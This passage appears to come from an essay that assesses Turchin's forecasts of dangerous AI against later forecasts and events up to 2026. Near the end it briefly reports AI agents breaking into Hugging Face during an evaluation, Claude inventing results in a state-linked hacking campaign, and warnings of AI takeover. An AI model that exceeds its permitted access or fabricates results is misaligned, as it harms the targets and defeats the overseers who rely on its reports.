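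Andrey Korotayev, who studies such curves, found that the rate of major transitions almost perfectly fits a curve that rises in inverse proportion to the time left before 2029. He presented the result in slides from a talk, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017). Yet he doesn't expect a singularity. His fuller analysis, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, interprets the date as the point after which change will begin to slow down. The curve is equally consistent with both views, because it can show roughly when a trend must break, but not whether the cause will be AI, a catastrophe or a slowdown, as it was for population.

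The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the idea of sustained accelerating growth. According to Bareis and colleagues, he argues that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is coming to an end, and that research is becoming less productive. He also argues that limited resources and the laws of physics will eventually constrain any path to better AI.

Turchin had already answered the point about chips. Even if transistors stop shrinking, companies can link more chips together, design them specifically for AI and spend more money. Better algorithms also help. In one contest, the computing time needed to train a network fell 150-fold in a year. He has less to say about research productivity, since he agrees that new ideas bring diminishing returns. But Thorstad is arguing against growth that continues until machines surpass humans by as much as humans surpass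 mice. Dangerous AI only needs to get somewhere near the human level, so Thorstad's objections weaken the argument from hyperbolic curves more than the argument from neural network trends.

### Gott's formula

Yudkowsky suggested that AI depends on one crucial idea, which would make its timing unpredictable. Turchin replies that someone is more likely to find the idea as more people look for it. To estimate the wait, he borrows a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott had no reason to think he had come at a special moment, so he gave a 75% chance that the Wall was past the first quarter of its life, and would therefore be gone by 1993. The Wall fell in 1989, within the period he'd estimated.

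Turchin dates AI research from 1951, which made it 67 years old in 2018. Gott's formula gives even odds that AI arrives within another 67 years, by 2085. But the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, and Turchin reasons that this could shorten the wait by the same factor, to about seven years, which gives a date of 2025.

He didn't need that last step to get an early date. Let f be the fraction of the whole process that is already over, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The remaining time is less than x times the elapsed time whenever f is greater than 1/(1 + x), and the chance of that is

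1 − 1/(1 + x) = x/(1 + x).

Even odds correspond to x = 1. A 10% chance corresponds to x = 1/9, and 67/9 is about 7.4 years, so the unadjusted formula already gives a 10% chance of AI by about 2025. It also gives 5% by 2021 and 15% by 2030. These figures nearly match those Turchin took from the survey of AI researchers, although the only fact about AI used in the formula is the year research began.

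This match doesn't support the survey, because the formula gives anything a 10% chance of ending within one-ninth of its current age. In 1987, when AI research was 36 years old, it would have given a 10% chance of success by 1991. In 2026, it gives the same chance by 2034. The early date comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in a process that will succeed, and the date would be the same if AI research had made no progress.

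Turchin had already used the method in *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* (2015), where he counted the amount of research instead of the years. If research doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as much of it as all the years before, so he calculated even odds of AI by 2020. He admitted that his moment of observation wasn't random. One reader asked whether the method also predicted success for the EmDrive, a proposed space engine that many physicists consider impossible. Turchin answered that it should work where people are clearly trying to build something physically possible. Another reader pointed out that the growth of AI research could stop for other reasons, such as a lack of resources.

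The 2021 revision adds that interest in this sort of argument doubles every five to ten years. Turchin says that anyone who knows the argument is therefore likely to be living near the end of AI research, although he allows that some other global catastrophe could end that research. People might also lose interest. *meta doomsday*, a spoof on Branwen's website, applies Gott's formula to people who make such arguments and gives a 50% chance that they will have disappeared by 2043. The writer Freddie deBoer, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* quotes at length, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. He argues that since our time is probably nothing special, we should doubt claims that we live at a turning point.

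### Do the methods agree?

Turchin's summary table includes one more method, an analogy with the nuclear arms race. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the United States had a bomb six years later. Turchin compares the neural network breakthrough of 2012 to the discovery of fission. He compares 2017, when he thinks major powers began competing over AI, to 1939. If it takes four to six years to turn such an idea into a weapon, military AI or self-improving AI should appear in the early 2020s.

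One arms race is not much to generalize from, and the timing differs: the step that took one year for nuclear weapons took five for AI. By Turchin's own account, a globally catastrophic nuclear war became possible only after 10–20 years. Counting from 2017, the analogy would put catastrophically dangerous AI at 2027–2037, not 2022.

The table in the 2019 manuscript labels all its early dates as the "first 5 percent" of the probability. These are the entries, with what each date really measures:

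| Method | Earliest date | Median date | What the earliest date measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 2021 | 2062? | A 5% chance of human-level AI |
| Hardware | "Now, as of 2017" | none | Computers matching a lowish brain estimate |
| Neural network performance | 2022 | none | Test scores reaching human level |
| Number of "neurons" | 2021 (IBM) | 2025 (Google) | An IBM system matching the brain's neuron count |
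| Nuclear analogy | 2022 | none | The time from Einstein's letter to the bomb |
| Hyperbolic history | 2025 | 2030 | The average of two dates for human-level AI |

The rows for training data and funding are blank. Only the survey date is the date of a 5% chance. Most of the others are the years in which a trend would reach some level if it continued, so they are closer to central guesses. Mixing the two doesn't always favor Turchin, because a forecaster whose central guess is 2025 should reach 5% even earlier. But similar dates can hide a large disagreement, such as between a 5% chance by 2022 and an even chance by 2022.

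Turchin calls his sources "partly independent" and accepts that visible trends influence the polls, but the sources overlap more than this suggests. The trends in test scores and parameters, the nuclear analogy and the corrected version of Panov's series all use the neural network breakthrough of 2012 as a starting point or a key date. If progress had stalled after that breakthrough, all four would have failed. Gott's formula in its basic form doesn't depend on 2012, but it would have given an early date whatever AI researchers had achieved. Turchin dropped the table from the 2021 revision but still presents the agreement between the methods as evidence in its abstract.

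## How the forecast compares with later forecasts and with events up to 2026

In his 2021 revision, Turchin claims that dangerous AI has about a 10% chance of arriving before 2030. Comparisons with later forecasts can easily repeat a mistake in his summary table, which put dates for a 5% chance next to central guesses. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2045 doesn't contradict Turchin, because the same person might also give it a 10% chance by 2030.

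Comparing forecasts requires looking at the event each one predicts as well as the percentage. An AI that could do every job would almost certainly be powerful enough to count as dangerous, but less capable AI could be dangerous too. Anyone who gives AI that can do every job a 10% chance before 2030 should therefore give dangerous AI about that chance or higher. A lower figure for AI that can do every job is weak evidence about how likely dangerous AI is.

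### Forecasts since 2019

By 2021, Turchin's estimate of a 10% chance before 2030 looked cautious next to the forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. Turchin reports that the site's forecast was a 25% chance of AI arriving before 2031 and a 50% chance by 2045, but he doesn't explain what the site counted as AI.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a more detailed model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Like Turchin, she compared computers with brains, but she estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI, not just to run one. She put the chance of such an AI at about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved the 15% date to 2030 and the median to about 2040. Transformative AI would probably also be able to do catastrophic damage, so her revised estimate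 supports Turchin's.

In the fall of 2023, the group behind the 2016 survey of AI researchers repeated it on a larger scale, with 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The survey again asked when to expect high-level machine intelligence, and the combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 16% by 2030, the same figure Turchin took from the earlier survey.

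The median in the new survey was 14 years earlier than in the 2016 survey, but the 10% date was two years later, 2027 instead of 2025. In the 2022 survey, the 10% date was 2029. Turchin's argument depends on the early part of the curve, and the new survey gave no reason to bring that date forward.

The wording still made a large difference. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. For machines doing every task, respondents who were asked to name the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. A reader could therefore still cite some of the survey answers to dismiss the chance of an early arrival.

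People's sense of what counts as early also changed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that people had come to describe human-level AI in 10 or 20 years as a long way off. Turchin had given the same window in 2019 as a warning that dangerous AI could come soon.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published some of the best-known early dates for AGI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

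Those medians have moved a good deal. One of the group's milestones, the Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

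The group's November forecast is much bolder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose an all-AI research staff over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

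Their main new evidence came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's internal models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That implies a speedup from AI of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

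Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

This relies heavily on one measurement. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain. But the forecast could be well off and still support Turchin's argument. If there is an even chance of a deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown would rule out such AI before 2028, the group's lowest figure falls from 35% to 17.5%. That is still above 10%, and it applies to an earlier date and a more capable system.

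People who lead AI research have also given early dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). By this he means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Both men work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to treat their optimism with some care.

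In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). That period ends in late 2029, almost the same deadline as Turchin's. Christiano gave no probability, but his claim is far stronger than Turchin's because it concerns the catastrophe itself, not just AI dangerous enough to cause one.

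| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| Turchin | 2021 | Dangerous AI | 10% before 2030 |
| Metaculus | 2021 | Arrival of AI, not defined by Turchin | 25% before 2031, 50% by 2045 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 50% by about 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
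| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| Legg | 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |

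Most recent errors in forecasting AI have been underestimates of progress, though forecasters could still all be getting carried away together. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

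The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. One surprise can't show that 7% was wrong, but it illustrates Turchin's reason for planning around early dates even when they are unlikely.

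Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and more open-ended work.

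The argument by Kapoor and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that AI will automate most jobs by 2028, even if it is capable of doing so. It has less force against Turchin's claim, because a dangerous AI doesn't need millions of firms to reorganize around it. One laboratory, army or group of attackers might be enough. But attackers are organizations too, and they need equipment, skilled people and time to learn. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient in the meantime.

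### Which milestones came true

In 2021, Turchin admitted that the earliest of his dates had been wrong. He also revisited a forecast by Shakirov, who had extrapolated the progress of neural networks and predicted AGI between 2021 and 2026. Errors on ImageNet had continued to fall after Shakirov's forecast, but Turchin noted that nobody had beaten the best score since early 2020, and AGI had not arrived.

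In the revision, Turchin expected roughly human-level performance around 2025, and possibly as early as 2023. AI's test results roughly matched this forecast. For example, FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, was meant to challenge AI for a long time, but Todd reports that AI solved 40% of it by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Some people think AI has now reached the human level in general. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard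 setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Turchin's 2019 measure was the ability to do most human work, and AI had not clearly met it by the end of 2026. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues still place the replacement of human AI researchers in the future, although research is the work AI companies have most reason to automate. So the trend in test scores held up well, but getting from high scores to general ability took longer, as it had with ImageNet.

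The prediction that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters by 2024 failed. The largest model Turchin listed, from October 2021, had 530 billion. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest models with a published count, had 671 billion, about 1/150 of the predicted number. It used only 37 billion of them to process each token, according to its developer's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

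The computing power used to train frontier AI models kept growing quickly, but much more slowly than the trend Turchin cited, a doubling every 3.5 months. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI found that it had grown four- to fivefold a year on average since 2010. Over six years, that rate multiplies computing power by between 4,000 and 16,000, compared with about 1.5 million under the trend Turchin cited.

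Performance arrived almost when Turchin expected, even though networks and training runs were much smaller than he had forecast. Todd credits training on large amounts of text, further training by trial and error, more computation while a model works on an answer, and software that lets it act as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Turchin's trends in size and training data mostly cover the first of these factors. He did expect developers to add things such as memory and vision to language models, but he had no trend for how much a model might gain from using more computation on an answer. By 2026, AI Futures Project described the idea that training computation alone determines ability as "increasingly fraught".

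Turchin's next milestone was a "robotic brain" that could understand commands, model the world and control a body well enough to make breakfast. In 2021 he thought the path to one over the next five years was fairly straightforward, and that self-driving cars were the most direct way to near-human AI. The systems that came closest to near-human AI instead grew out of language models, and their most impressive results were in mathematics and programming.

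Some of Turchin's less precise predictions have held up better. He thought that near-human AI might be far better than people at some things and worse at others, giving the example of an AI that was better at mathematics but worse at common sense. He also expected AI to speed up its own development inside "self-improving organizations", companies whose software helps them design more software, before any system could improve itself alone. This closely matches METR's findings at Anthropic, where models appear to be speeding up work on their successors, with people still involved.

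### Does dangerous AI already exist?

In 2021 Turchin thought the first kinds of dangerous AI might appear in five years, around 2026. The first might be a narrow system that made it easier to build biological weapons. He expected an AI that could improve itself independently to come later, closer to 2030.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In one of its trials, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring biological weapons as people with only the internet. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with an agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological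 harm (*ChatGPT agent System Card*, 2025).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In its latest release, Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic evidently thinks some of the model's abilities are too risky to give to everyone, though the safeguards don't prove that it could cause a catastrophe.

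There is more direct evidence on hacking, because people have already used AI for it. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes invented results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR's investigation that August. Both incidents were serious, but neither was close to a global catastrophe.

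Whether this amounts to dangerous AI depends on which of Turchin's definitions one uses. His 2021 wording requires AI to speed up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude, which means at least a hundredfold. A 2.5-fold improvement in the score of a written plan is far smaller, and a plan is much easier to produce than a weapon. The 2019 wording requires only enough power to create a risk of global catastrophe. By that looser standard, dangerous AI may already exist, since developers can't rule out that AI could contribute meaningfully to biological weapons. However, this uncertainty reflects the limits of their tests and doesn't demonstrate that AI can make such a contribution.

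Restricting access to a model could make a catastrophe much less likely, but the model would remain just as capable and therefore just as dangerous by Turchin's definition. How much the likelihood falls depends on how well such safeguards work and whether other developers use them.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that dangerous AI doesn't exist. If it did exist and had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, matching the estimate Turchin cites for nuclear war, there would still be a 97% chance of no catastrophe in the first three years.

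If 2030 came without any dangerous AI, that would not refute Turchin, because he gave that outcome a 90% chance. A skeptic who had put the probability of dangerous AI at 2% would have given it 98%, so the result would favor the skeptic by a factor of only 98/90, or about 1.09. If dangerous AI did arrive before 2030, the evidence would favor Turchin by a factor of five (10% against 2%).
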